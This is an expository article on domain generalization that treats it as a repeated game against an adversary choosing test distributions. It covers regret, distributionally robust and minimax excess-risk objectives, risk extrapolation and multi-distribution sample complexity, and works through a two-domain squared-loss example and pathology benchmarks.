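# Domain generalization as a repeated game against adversarially chosen test distributions

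## What is domain generalization, and what does regret measure?

Domain generalization is the machine learning problem of training a predictor on data from several sources and then using it on data from a source it was not trained on. For example, a hospital group might train a tumour detector on slides from its current hospitals and install it in one that it buys next year. Theorists often model the problem as a game in which a learner picks a predictor and an adversary picks the source of the test data. In the online version, the game repeats over many rounds, the learner can revise its predictor after each one, and the learner is scored by its regret, a quantity from online learning theory.

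### Domains, risk and a case from pathology

A domain is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as an image, and y is its label. It is sometimes called an "environment" or "group". A loss function assigns each prediction a number, with larger numbers for worse predictions, and the risk of a predictor on a domain is its expected loss there. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. A predictor's excess risk on a domain is its risk minus the lowest risk of any allowed predictor there. This distinguishes a badly chosen predictor from a domain where every allowed predictor does badly.

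Most machine learning theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) pointed out that this assumption often fails in practice, and described domain generalization as transfer learning without any knowledge of the target task. Domain generalization is stricter than domain adaptation, where the learner at least has unlabelled data from the test domain.

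One of the ten datasets in the *WILDS* benchmark (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), for example, consists of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. Each input is a small patch of a slide, the label records whether the patch contains tumour, and each hospital is a domain. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain and image tissue. A standard network correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from its training hospitals, but only 70.3% of patches from a hospital outside the training set. Accuracy varied considerably between repeated training runs, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 6.4 points, but this variation was much smaller than the 22.9-point gap.

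The two figures come from different patches, so the new hospital's slides might just be harder, a weakness Koh and colleagues discuss in general terms. This is less of a problem in their wildlife data, where they randomly split the domains, 323 camera traps, so the test cameras should be about as difficult as the training cameras. The score (macro F1, an average that gives rare species the same weight as common ones) still fell from 47.0 to 31.0.

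Newer pathology models have the same problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) examined ten foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for reuse across many tasks. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre, and the centre was easier to predict from a model's output than the type of cancer. The study traced the classification errors to images of other classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues later evaluated 20 models and found none fully robust. Models with more training data tended to do better, but performance still dropped between centres even after corrections to both the images and the models' representations.

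The standard training method in the WILDS experiments is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss over all data seen so far. ERM pools the patches regardless of hospital, so a hospital that supplies half the data gets half the weight in the average. The single-round worst-case objective instead minimizes the highest risk over a set of possible test domains.

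### Why every theory limits the test domains

So far we have assumed no relation between the new hospital and the old ones. Without one, no tumour detector is guaranteed to work at the new hospital, because the correct label of every patch there could be the opposite of the detector's output, giving an error rate of 100%.

It is also not enough to rule out such a hospital by assuming that a single rule connects tissue to diagnosis everywhere. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where one fixed rule labels a countably infinite set of inputs with 0 or 1, and the learner knows a list of candidate rules that contains the true one. It proves that if the list has at least three rules, then for any M, however large, there is a set of M training inputs from which no learner can identify the true rule in every case.

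The proof needs only three of the candidates. Each gives 0 or 1 at any input, so at least two of them agree there. Since there are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs, some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the M training inputs are drawn from those, the training data are identical whichever rule of the pair is true, so the learner gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one.

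Exact identification is a lot to ask, but tolerating small errors does not rescue the learner. Yang and colleagues show that if the test distribution gives every input positive probability, there is still some error level that no fixed amount of training data can guarantee to beat when the training region is arbitrary. Coverage does help. If training samples can come from anywhere in the input space, and the list of candidates is finite, a large enough sample suffices for any accuracy one likes. (This holds because one rule labels everything. When the rule itself changes between domains, as it may in domain generalization, coverage of the inputs is not enough.)

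So proving a positive result requires restricting the test domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) states this requirement as an assumption that some statistical regularity holds across training and test domains, and notes that algorithms differ in which regularity they assume. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) lists several restrictions from earlier theory: test domains that are mixtures of the training domains, domains related by transformations of the data, bounded ratios between domains' probability densities, and causal assumptions. It makes the milder assumptions that the domains are random draws from some larger distribution and that at least one predictor does reasonably well on all of them.

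*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) gives negative results on learnability when the domains are unrestricted. But when each domain's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution within each class, linear predictors can generalize from enough training domains to new ones. Some restrictions also seem hard to avoid. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) cites a proof by Ahuja and colleagues that generalization is impossible, even in a simple linear setting, unless training and test data overlap in the features that cause the label. In the online formulation, the adversary can play mixtures of a finite list of domains or, in a harder version, combinations that extend a limited distance beyond those mixtures.

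### Online learning and regret

Online learning has no separate training and test phases. In each round t, from 1 to T, the learner commits to a choice b_t without knowing the loss function f_t, then incurs the loss f_t(b_t). The learner need not assume any probability model for the loss functions, and an adversary may pick them. *A Linearly Convergent Conditional Gradient Algorithm* (2013) distinguishes two kinds of feedback. Under full information, the learner sees the whole function f_t after choosing, so it knows the loss of every other choice. Under bandit feedback, it learns only the number f_t(b_t). For the tumour detector, full information would mean knowing, after each new hospital, how any detector would have performed there. A large labelled sample from that hospital gives this information approximately.

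An adversary can make every choice expensive, so the total loss on its own is a poor measure of how well the learner played. Regret compares it with a baseline. In the form that *Logarithmic Regret for Online Gradient Descent Beyond Strong Convexity* (2018) uses, regret after T rounds is

R_T = [f_1(b_1) + ... + f_T(b_T)] − min over b of [f_1(b) + ... + f_T(b)].

The subtracted term is the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight. This predictor is chosen using all T loss functions, which gives it an advantage over the learner, but it must stay the same in every round. A learner that changes its predictor at the right times can therefore have negative regret.

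Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than T. Per-round regret, R_T / T, then tends to zero (or below), so in the limit the learner's average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed predictor. The slower regret grows, the faster this happens. After 10,000 rounds, regret equal to the square root of T would be 100, or 0.01 per round, while regret equal to the natural logarithm of T would be about 9.2, or less than 0.001 per round.

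### Convex and strongly convex losses

Which of these rates a learner can reach depends on the shape of the losses. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It is strongly convex if, midway between the two points, the graph also lies below the line by at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance between their inputs. For a smooth function of one variable, this means the second derivative never drops below some positive constant. In the standard examples from *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018), linear functions are convex but have no curvature, while a quadratic such as b^2 is strongly convex.

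Online gradient descent, which takes a step downhill on the latest loss function, keeps regret within a constant multiple of the square root of T for convex losses with bounded slope. With different step sizes, it keeps regret within a constant multiple of log T for strongly convex losses. *Logarithmic Regret for Online Gradient Descent Beyond Strong Convexity* notes that neither rate can be improved in general.

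Curvature helps because it keeps the best choice so far from moving much between rounds. The sum of a hundred strongly convex losses is a steep bowl, and adding one more loss of bounded slope can shift its lowest point only slightly. But the sum of linear losses on an interval is itself linear, so unless the slopes cancel exactly, its lowest point is at one end of the interval, and a single new round can move it to the other end.

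### The two-domain example

The smallest useful case has two domains and no inputs. The learner predicts a number b between −1 and 1, and its loss is (b − y)^2 / 2 when the label is y. The label is always +1 in domain A and always −1 in domain B, so the risk of b is (b − 1)^2 / 2 on A and (b + 1)^2 / 2 on B. Predicting b = 1 gives a risk of 0 on A and 2 on B, while predicting b = 0 gives a risk of 1/2 on both.

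Now mix the domains, so that a label comes from A with probability p and from B with probability 1 − p. The mean label is m = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The risk of b on the mixture is the weighted sum of its risks on A and B:

p(b − 1)^2 / 2 + (1 − p)(b + 1)^2 / 2 = (b^2 − 2mb + 1) / 2 = (b − m)^2 / 2 + (1 − m^2) / 2.

The last term, half the variance of the label, does not depend on b, so no prediction can remove it. The best choice is b = m, and any other choice has excess risk (b − m)^2 / 2. For instance, if three quarters of the labels come from A, then m is 1/2, the unavoidable risk is 3/8, and predicting 0 adds 1/8. The second derivative in b is 1 for every mixture, so every loss the adversary can build by mixing A and B is strongly convex with the same constant.

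Regret is easy to compute here because each round's unavoidable term appears in both the learner's total and the baseline, so it cancels. If the rounds have mean labels m_1, ..., m_T, the best fixed prediction is their average. Suppose the adversary plays A, A, A, B. The average is 1/2, and, leaving out the unavoidable terms, always predicting 1/2 gives a loss of 1/8 in each of the first three rounds and 9/8 in the last, for a total of 1.5. A learner that always predicts 0 has a total loss of 2, so its regret is 0.5. A learner that starts at 0 and then applies ERM predicts 0, 1, 1, 1 and has losses of 1/2, 0, 0 and 2, so its regret is 1. ERM does worse than always predicting 0 in this example, which is unsurprising with only four rounds and a switch at the end.

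Low regret need not mean low loss. If A and B alternate for an even number of rounds, the best fixed prediction is 0, which has a loss of 1/2 in every round. A learner that always predicts 0 therefore has zero regret despite that loss.

### Where the online formulation came from

*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) brought the two subjects together. The final version appeared in March 2022 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. Rosenfeld and colleagues saw two gaps in the existing theory. First, researchers commonly held that ERM can interpolate between training domains but cannot extrapolate beyond them, and that extrapolation is much harder, but these claims were vague and had no formal backing. Second, theory concentrated on the worst test domain in a single round,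 which they considered too conservative for most uses because the next domain is rarely chosen to hurt the predictor. They let the learner refine its predictor as new domains arrive and asked how quickly its regret per round can fall. They meant this to supplement the single-round analysis, which they still thought suitable for safety-critical applications where even a tiny mistake is fatal.

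## What does the single-round worst-case objective ask for?

In the single-round game, the learner commits to one predictor b. The adversary then looks at b and picks the test domain from the playable set, which contains every test domain that the theory allows. If L_e(b) is the risk of b on domain e, the adversary picks the domain where L_e(b) is highest, so the learner's best choice solves

min over b of [max over e in the playable set of L_e(b)].

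This kind of problem is called distributionally robust optimization (DRO), and the protection it offers depends on the playable set. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) notes that earlier work usually let the adversary play any distribution within some distance of a single training distribution. A very small distance has much the same effect as ordinary regularization (penalizing complicated predictors), while a large one admits implausible distributions and makes the predictor too cautious.

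Sagawa and colleagues instead used group DRO, where the training data come in known groups and the adversary can play any mixture of them. One of their datasets has 4,795 training photographs of birds, grouped by type of bird and background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56. These carry about 1% of the weight in the average loss that ERM minimizes, but in group DRO they count for as much as any other group.

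### Why mixtures change nothing

As with A and B in the two-domain example, the risk of b on a mixture of E domains with weights λ_1, ..., λ_E is the weighted sum

λ_1 L_1(b) + ... + λ_E L_E(b).

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed its largest term. The adversary can reach that term by putting all the weight on the domain where b has the highest risk. So the worst mixture and the worst single domain give the same risk for every b, and minimizing over b gives the same answer in both games. Rosenfeld and colleagues state this as their first proposition. The proof requires no assumptions about the shape of the loss or the class of predictors.

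In the two-domain example, predicting b = 0.5 gives a risk of 0.125 on A and 1.125 on B. An equal mixture gives 0.625, so the adversary does better by playing B alone. The worst-case risk of any b is (1 + |b|)^2 / 2, which reaches its minimum of 1/2 at b = 0.

If a detector has an error rate of at most 10% at each of five hospitals, its error rate is also at most 10% on any mixture of their patients. The error rate could be higher at a sixth hospital whose patients are not such a mixture.

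### Extrapolation with negative weights

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) assumed that test domains vary in the same directions as the training domains, but possibly by more. They still required the weights to sum to 1 but let each weight fall as low as −α, where the user chooses α. With two domains and α = 0.5, for instance, the adversary can put a weight of 1.5 on one domain and −0.5 on the other.

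The adversary's best choice is again easy to find. Start by giving every domain the minimum weight, −α. These weights sum to −Eα, so the adversary still has 1 + Eα to hand out, and it gains most by giving all of it to the domain with the highest risk. The learner therefore minimizes

(1 + Eα) × max over e of L_e(b) − α × [L_1(b) + ... + L_E(b)].

This is Rosenfeld and colleagues' second proposition. The expression also equals the worst risk plus α times the sum of the gaps between the worst risk and each domain's risk. When α is 0, it reduces to group DRO. As α grows, each gap adds more to the total, and the learner may accept a higher risk on easy domains to bring the risks closer together.

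Krueger and colleagues tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The share of green digits that are high is 80% in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain. In any mixture of the training domains, this share is between 80% and 90%. But a weight of 8 on the first domain and −7 on the second gives 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1, so if the domains differ in nothing else, the test domain is in the extrapolation set for α = 7.

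The predictor trained for mixtures relied on colour and got 88.9% accuracy in training but 22.3% in the test domain. The one trained for extrapolation got 72.4% in training and 66.1% in the test domain. Krueger and colleagues note that some of these results relied on tuning with test data, which a real learner would not have, so the true advantage of training for extrapolation may be smaller.

Not every extrapolation is a possible test domain. In the two-domain example, weights of 1.5 on A and −0.5 on B give the label −1 a probability of −0.5. The "risk" of predicting b = 1 is then 1.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1, although the loss is never negative. So the adversary reweights risks, and its weights may not correspond to a real population.

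Rosenfeld and colleagues found it unsatisfying that the adversary has only E options worth considering in either game. Intuitively, extrapolation should be harder than interpolation, but the single-round objective does not show why. They do find a difference between the two in the repeated game.

### Worst-case risk and worst-case excess risk

Some domains are noisier than others, and worst-case risk handles this badly. Suppose the labels in domain B still average −1 but now have noise with variance 2. The noise adds half its variance to the risk of every prediction, so the risk on B becomes (b + 1)^2 / 2 + 1.

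The worst-case risk is now lowest at b = −0.5, where the two risks are equal. Minimizing the worst-case excess risk instead gives b = 0, as it would without the noise.

| Prediction | Risk on A | Risk on B | Excess risk on A | Excess risk on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At b = −0.5, the learner has more than doubled its excess risk on A to reduce a risk on B that is mostly noise. Extrapolation does not help. The two risks are equal at −0.5, so the gap term is zero and −0.5 stays optimal for every α. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish noise from a poor fit, and it did badly on synthetic tasks where the noise varied.

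*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposed minimizing the worst-case excess risk. "Regret" here means excess risk on one distribution, not regret over a sequence of rounds.

Their counterexample to DRO has two domains and two allowed predictions, 0.3 and 0.6, with squared loss. The label is always 0.1 in the first domain, while in the second, noisy domain it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Predicting 0.3 has a risk of 0.04 on the first domain and 0.29 on the second, and predicting 0.6 has risks of 0.25 and 0.26. DRO picks 0.6 because its worst risk is lower, 0.26 against 0.29. But 0.6 has an excess risk of 0.21 on the first domain, while 0.3 has an excess risk of at most 0.03 on either domain.

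Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favours DRO. Three predictors have risks of 0, 0.5 and slightly over 0.5 on the first domain, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on the second. The worst-case excess risks are 0.6, 0.5 and slightly over 0.5, so their method picks the second predictor. DRO picks the third, which is a little worse on the first domain and much better on the second. They call the third predictor arguably the right choice.

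I expect the better objective to depend on the application. A regulator who sets a maximum error rate cares about risk, while a developer who wants the best achievable performance in each domain cares about excess risk.

*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung et al., 2024) gives a further reason to prefer excess risk under squared loss. In a single domain, minimizing risk also minimizes the predictor's distance from the mean label, because the label's variance is constant. Across domains the variance differs, so the domain with the highest risk may not be the one where the predictor is furthest from the mean label.

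If the objective is excess risk instead, the adversary can still do as well with a single domain as with any mixture. One predictor has to serve every domain in a mixture, so the lowest achievable risk on the mixture is at least the weighted average of the lowest achievable risks on its domains. The excess risk on the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the excess risks on its domains, which is no greater than the largest of them.

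### What Agarwal and Zhang prove

Their theorem covers a learner with n samples from one training distribution. It assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and does not change too sharply with the prediction. There must be finitely many test distributions, and none may make any outcome more than B times as likely as it was in training. (If the training data pool E domains in equal shares, each domain meets this condition with B = E.) Then, with high probability, the learned predictor's excess risk on every test distribution is at most

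[the lowest worst-case excess risk of any allowed predictor] + [a term of order B / √n].

The second term also depends on how rich the class of predictors is and how many test distributions there are. More data shrinks this term but not the first, which is 0.5 in the two-domain example because no single number is close to both +1 and −1. The guarantee is useful when at least one predictor does nearly as well on each domain as a specialist would.

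With squared loss and a convex class of predictors (one that contains every average of its members), the second term can fall as fast as B / n if the first term is close to zero. DRO has no such fast rate for its own objective, since Agarwal and Zhang construct a case with two test distributions where DRO's worst-case risk approaches the optimum no faster than about 1 / √n.

Minimizing excess risk takes more computation because the learner does not know the lowest achievable risk on each domain. Agarwal and Zhang estimate these values from the data, and their algorithm solves a full weighted ERM problem at every step. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid the full solve in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* by training one extra model per domain alongside the main one. Each extra model gives a running estimate of its domain's lowest risk. The estimates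 start out too high, but the error shrinks quickly enough to keep the convergence rate nearly optimal.

For squared loss, Hastings and colleagues replace the excess risk with an equivalent quantity that doesn't require a separate ERM solution for each domain. They report that this greatly reduces computation with neural networks when there are many groups. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Mirror Descent Algorithms for Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2024) develops methods that use loss values instead of gradients.

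### Repeated play as a way to solve the single-round problem

Many algorithms for the single-round problem run a repeated game during training. In each of T steps, the learner picks a predictor b_t and a simulated adversary picks weights q_t on the domains. The learner's loss, which is the adversary's gain, is the risk of b_t on the mixture with weights q_t. Both players use low-regret algorithms.

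Let V be the average loss over the T steps. The learner's average regret, r_L, is V minus the average loss of the best fixed predictor against the same weights. The adversary's average regret, r_A, is the average loss that the best fixed weights would have caused, minus V. Let b̄ be the average of all the predictors, and suppose the risks are convex.

Convexity means that the risk of b̄ on any domain is at most the average risk of b_1, ..., b_T on that domain. The largest of these averages across domains is V + r_A by the definition of r_A, so the worst-case risk of b̄ is at most V + r_A.

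Next, let L* be the lowest worst-case risk that any predictor can achieve. The predictor that achieves it never has a risk above L*, whatever the weights, so the best fixed predictor's average loss is at most L*. It follows that V is at most L* + r_L. Putting the two together,

worst-case risk of b̄ ≤ L* + r_L + r_A.

For example, if each player's average regret is 0.01, b̄ is within 0.02 of the optimum. Agarwal and Zhang use the same idea, which they credit to Freund and Schapire, but their learner sees the weights before it moves and picks the best predictor for them. Its regret is never positive, so the bound depends only on the adversary's regret.

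The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start with equal weights on the groups and any predictor.
2. Pick a group at random and draw one training example from it.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Move the predictor downhill on the example's loss, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.
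5. Repeat from step 2. For the convergence guarantee, output the average of the predictors.

Groups with high losses gain weight, and the predictor then takes larger steps on their examples. The two-domain example with the noisy B shows this if we replace the random examples with exact risks and update both groups at once. We start at b = 0 with equal weights and choose η so that a weight doubles for each unit of risk. The risks are 0.5 on A and 1.5 on B, so B's weight becomes twice A's, giving 1/3 on A and 2/3 on B. The mean label of this mixture is −1/3, so b becomes −1/6 if the learner moves halfway towards it. After more steps, b settles at −0.5, the worst-case optimum, and the weights settle at 1/4 on A and 3/4 on B.

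Mixtures don't change the objective, but they do affect the learner's best response. At b = −0.5 the two risks are equal, so the adversary is indifferent between all weights, but −0.5 is the learner's best response only when the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. If the adversary always played B, the learner would move to −1.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error of the averaged predictor falls in proportion to 1 / √T. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the method needs on the order of E^2 log E / ε^2 samples for E groups to get within ε of the optimum, while the known lower bound is of order E / ε^2. Drawing one example from every group at each step reduces the number of samples to order E log E / ε^2, as does drawing from a single group and updating the weights with an algorithm designed for bandit feedback.

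The averaging argument does not apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters. Sagawa and colleagues give a non-convex example with two data points where the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimizing any fixed weighting of the two losses leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. So there may be no group weights that make weighted ERM equivalent to group DRO. And if a network fits every training example perfectly, its loss is zero in every group, so it minimizes both the ERM and group DRO objectives.

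*Adaptive Data Collection for Robust Learning Across Multiple Distributions* (Zang, Turkcan and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated play to decide which data to label. In its motivating example, a city has three traffic cameras and can annotate only 2,500 images. At each step, the algorithm picks the camera whose estimated loss plus a margin for uncertainty is highest, labels a batch of its images and takes a gradient step. For convex losses and E sources, the averaged model's expected worst-case risk after T steps is within order √(E ln T / T) of the optimum.

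### How much data the single-round problem needs

Multi-distribution learning studies how many samples a learner needs when it can choose which domains to sample. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) requires the learner to output, with high probability, a classifier whose highest error rate over the E domains is within ε of the lowest that any classifier in a given class can achieve. The VC dimension d measures the richness of the class as the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way.

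Learners that fix their sample sizes in advance are known to need on the order of dE / ε^2 samples for this, roughly as many as they would need to learn each domain separately. Learners that adapt their sampling need only about (d + E) / ε^2. With d = 100, E = 20 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, adaptive sampling reduces the number of samples from 200,000 to 12,000. Most algorithms that reach the lower number simulate the game between a learner and an adversary.

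Adaptive sampling is slow if the learner has to wait for labels between rounds. Earlier algorithms that used the fewest samples needed a number of rounds that grew as 1 / ε^2. Haghtalab and colleagues show that about √E rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors. If some classifier makes no errors on any domain, a learner needs about d√E / ε samples with three rounds, compared with dE / ε with a single round.

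The lower-bound construction shows why more rounds help. One unknown domain needs about d samples to learn, about √E domains need d / √E each, and the rest need only d / E each. A learner with three rounds first takes d / E samples from every domain, which is enough to learn the easy ones. It then takes d / √E from each remaining domain, and finally d from the last one. Each round uses about d samples in total. A learner with only two rounds has to skip a stage and oversample many domains, so it uses about d√E samples.

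*Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) shows a limit to these reductions in sample size. It lets the learner output a separate classifier for each domain and assumes that the label noise is bounded. For a single domain, bounded noise reduces the number of samples needed from order 1 / ε^2 to order 1 / ε. For E domains, the paper proves that the learner still needs order E / ε^2 samples unless it treats each domain separately, because checking that a classifier is close to optimal on a noisy domain itself takes many samples.

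These results also concern only the domains that the learner sampled. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) considers an adversarial target domain that the learner has not seen. The learner has to do about as well there as the worst of the classifiers in the class that have low error on every source domain. Even for this modest goal, the number of samples needed grows with the product dE instead of the sum d + E.

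### A simulated adversary is not a test sequence

In all these solvers, the adversary is part of the training program, which computes the adversary's moves from data on the given domains. A bad predictor at an intermediate step does no harm, because the learner deploys only the final model. Low regret is useful here because it brings that model close to the single-round optimum.

In the online formulation, each round is a real deployment on a new test domain, and the learner's losses count from the first round. The learner is compared with the best fixed predictor for the domains that actually arrived, rather than with the lowest possible worst-case risk. Suppose the learner deploys b = 0, which minimizes worst-case risk in the original two-domain example, but every test domain is A. The learner then loses 1/2 in every round, while always predicting 1 would have had zero loss, so its regret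 after 100 rounds is 50.

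## How does the repeated game work, and what does falling regret guarantee?

The game of Rosenfeld and colleagues starts with a convex set of parameters for the learner to choose from, a loss function that is strongly convex in those parameters, and a list of E domains. The parameter set must contain the best parameters for every mixture of the domains, and every predictor must have finite risk on every domain. Each round t, from 1 to T, then goes as follows when the adversary plays mixtures:

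1. The learner picks parameters b_t.
2. The adversary, who knows b_t, picks weights λ_1, ..., λ_E that are non-negative and sum to 1.
3. The weights define the round's risk function, f_t(b) = λ_1 L_1(b) + ... + λ_E L_E(b), and the learner incurs the loss f_t(b_t).
4. The learner sees the whole function f_t and can use it in later rounds.

After round T, the learner's score is its regret against the best fixed predictor. The extrapolation version changes only step 2, by letting each weight fall as low as −α. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that step 2 could use any other well-defined set of playable distributions, such as all those within some distance of the given ones.

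The E domains only define the set the adversary can play from. They are not training data, so the learner has observed nothing when round 1 begins. The usual single-round setting is the special case in which the adversary plays each domain once and then picks the test domain in round E + 1. By that round, the learner has seen what a conventional learner sees in training.

In the two-domain example, the adversary therefore plays A and then B. Follow-the-leader (FTL), which in each round plays the predictor with the lowest total loss so far, predicts 0 (its arbitrary starting point), then 1, then 0. It loses 0.5 and 2 in the first two rounds, while always predicting 0 would have lost 0.5 each time, so it starts the real test with a regret of 1.5. Mistakes during training don't count against a conventional learner. The extra regret comes from only E rounds, and its contribution to per-round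 regret vanishes as T grows, but it could be most of the total regret over a short deployment.

### Why the score needs a baseline

Suppose the learner's only goal were a low total loss, and the adversary always played the domain with the highest risk for the current prediction. Nothing the learner did in one round would affect the next, so it would have no reason to use past rounds, and the game would be the single-round problem repeated T times. In the two-domain example, the learner could do no better than predict 0 every time and lose 1/2 per round.

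Subtracting the loss of the best fixed predictor changes which sequences are bad for the learner. When A arrives in every round, always predicting 0 has a regret of 50 after 100 rounds. FTL loses 1/2 in the first round, then predicts 1 and loses nothing more, so its regret is 0.5.

The adversary can do more damage to FTL by alternating A and B. FTL then predicts 0 before every A, and 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on before every B. Each domain that arrives is therefore the worst, or tied for worst, for the current prediction.

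| Domains over 100 rounds | Total loss of best fixed prediction | Regret of always predicting 0 | Regret of FTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| A and B alternating | 50 | 0 | 3.55 |

After 10,000 rounds, always predicting 0 beats FTL on the alternating sequence by just 5.86, because FTL's regret grows only logarithmically. On the constant sequence, always predicting 0 trails FTL by 4,999.5 after the same number of rounds.

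Rosenfeld and colleagues justify the switch with a similar case, in which a learner keeps playing the worst-case optimum and keeps meeting the same test domain. They think the learner should conclude that this domain is likely to continue, since an actively adversarial world is a less plausible explanation. It should then switch to the best predictor for that domain.

### What sublinear regret promises

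Suppose a learner's regret after T rounds is at most g(T) on every sequence that the adversary is allowed to play. Dividing by T gives

average loss of the learner ≤ average loss of the best fixed predictor + g(T) / T.

The last term tends to zero if g is sublinear, and the learner does not need to know the sequence in advance.

If the domains arrive at random, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best predictor for the average domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues also consider sequences so unfavourable that the best fixed predictor is invariant, meaning that it ignores useful signals because their relation to the label changes between domains. A tumour detector that ignores stain colour might be an example. With sublinear regret, the learner's average loss approaches the invariant predictor's or falls below it, and nobody has to decide beforehand which signals to discard.

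They call this strictly stronger than the usual guarantee for ERM because regret is under control at every T, while the ERM guarantee holds only in the limit. This is a little loose, because "sublinear" also describes only the limit. A guarantee for a deployment of 50 hospitals needs an explicit bound with known constants.

### Bad rounds and weak baselines

Sublinear regret does not imply a low loss on the next domain. Suppose A arrives 99 times and then B arrives. FTL predicts 1 by then, so it loses 2 in the last round, the highest loss possible in this example. The best fixed prediction for the whole sequence is 0.98, with a total loss of 1.98, and FTL's total is 2.5. The last round raises FTL's regret only from 0.5 to 0.52, because the best fixed prediction does almost as badly on B.

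Falling per-round regret also puts no useful limit on the number of bad rounds. After 10,000 rounds, a regret of √T allows 100 rounds in which the learner does worse than the baseline by 1. After a million rounds it allows 1,000, even though per-round regret has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001.

The baseline may be poor, as it is when A and B alternate. A baseline that can change over time would be more demanding.

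Regret also doesn't measure how the learner's predictions affect which domains come later. The adversary may react to the learner, but the baseline is scored on the domains that the learner actually met. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point this out for online learning in general in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Suppose the adversary plays A forever if the learner's first prediction is 1, and otherwise alternates A and B. FTL starting at 0 gets the alternating sequence and loses 53.55 over 100 rounds, yet its regret is only 3.55. A learner that always predicted 1 would have lost nothing, because the adversary would have played only A, but the baseline calculation scores the prediction 1 on the alternating sequence, where it loses 100. So if a detector's early mistakes drive certain patients to other hospitals, the effect on later rounds does not appear in its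 regret.

### Worst-case sequences in a world that is not hostile

Rosenfeld and colleagues do not expect real test domains to be adversarial, but they analyse the worst case to get a guarantee that holds whatever domains arrive. The worst case is now over whole sequences, and a sequence is bad only if the learner does much worse on it than some fixed predictor would have. On an easy sequence, some fixed predictor has low loss, so the same bound forces the learner's average loss down too. The single-round objective does not do this, because its optimum is the same whether the domains that arrive are easy or hard.

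They say that the benefits are especially clear when domains shift gradually. In the two-domain example, whether this holds depends on the path of the shift. If the mean label rises steadily from 1/2 to 1 over many rounds, as A's share of the mixture grows from three quarters to all of it, always predicting 0 loses an average of about 0.29 per round, excluding unavoidable risk, and FTL loses about 0.01.

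Now let the mean label rise from −1 to 1. FTL predicts the average of everything it has seen, so it lags increasingly behind, and by the end it predicts 0 when the right answer is 1. Its average excess risk is about 1/6. Always predicting 0, which is both the single-round solution and the best fixed predictor here, also has an average excess risk of 1/6. So FTL has almost no regret but does no better than the single-round solution, while a learner that predicted the previous round's mean label would have had almost no excess risk. I therefore read the claim about gradual shift as holding when one fixed predictor stays reasonably good throughout.

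### When one bad round is too many

Some mistakes are unacceptable however rare, so a good average is not always enough. If a detector misses most tumours at one hospital, good results at the next fifty do not help the patients at the first. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept this and reserve the single-round objective for such cases. Their framework allows the learner to suffer an avoidable loss in any round, as long as its regret per round is guaranteed to fall.

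The two-domain example shows that a learner cannot always guarantee both a cap on its risk in every round and regret that grows more slowly than T. If the learner must keep its risk at or below 1.125 whichever domain arrives, it can never predict above 0.5, because its risk on B would be too high. If A then arrives in every round, the learner has a risk of at least 0.125 each time while the best fixed predictor has none, so its regret grows in proportion to T. The same argument works for any cap below 2. The lowest possible cap, 0.5, forces the learner to predict 0 in every round.

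The single-round objective may not be enough for safety either. It finds the lowest cap that any predictor can meet, but that cap may still be too high for the application.

Plaut and colleagues argue that sublinear regret implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible, because it allows the learner any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as the average regret goes to zero. Instead of summing losses, they multiply each round's chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, to get the probability of avoiding it in all T rounds. If each of 10,000 rounds has a 1% chance of catastrophe, those chances sum to 100, which is √T and would count as low regret in the usual sense, but the probability of surviving all the rounds is about 2 × 10^−44.

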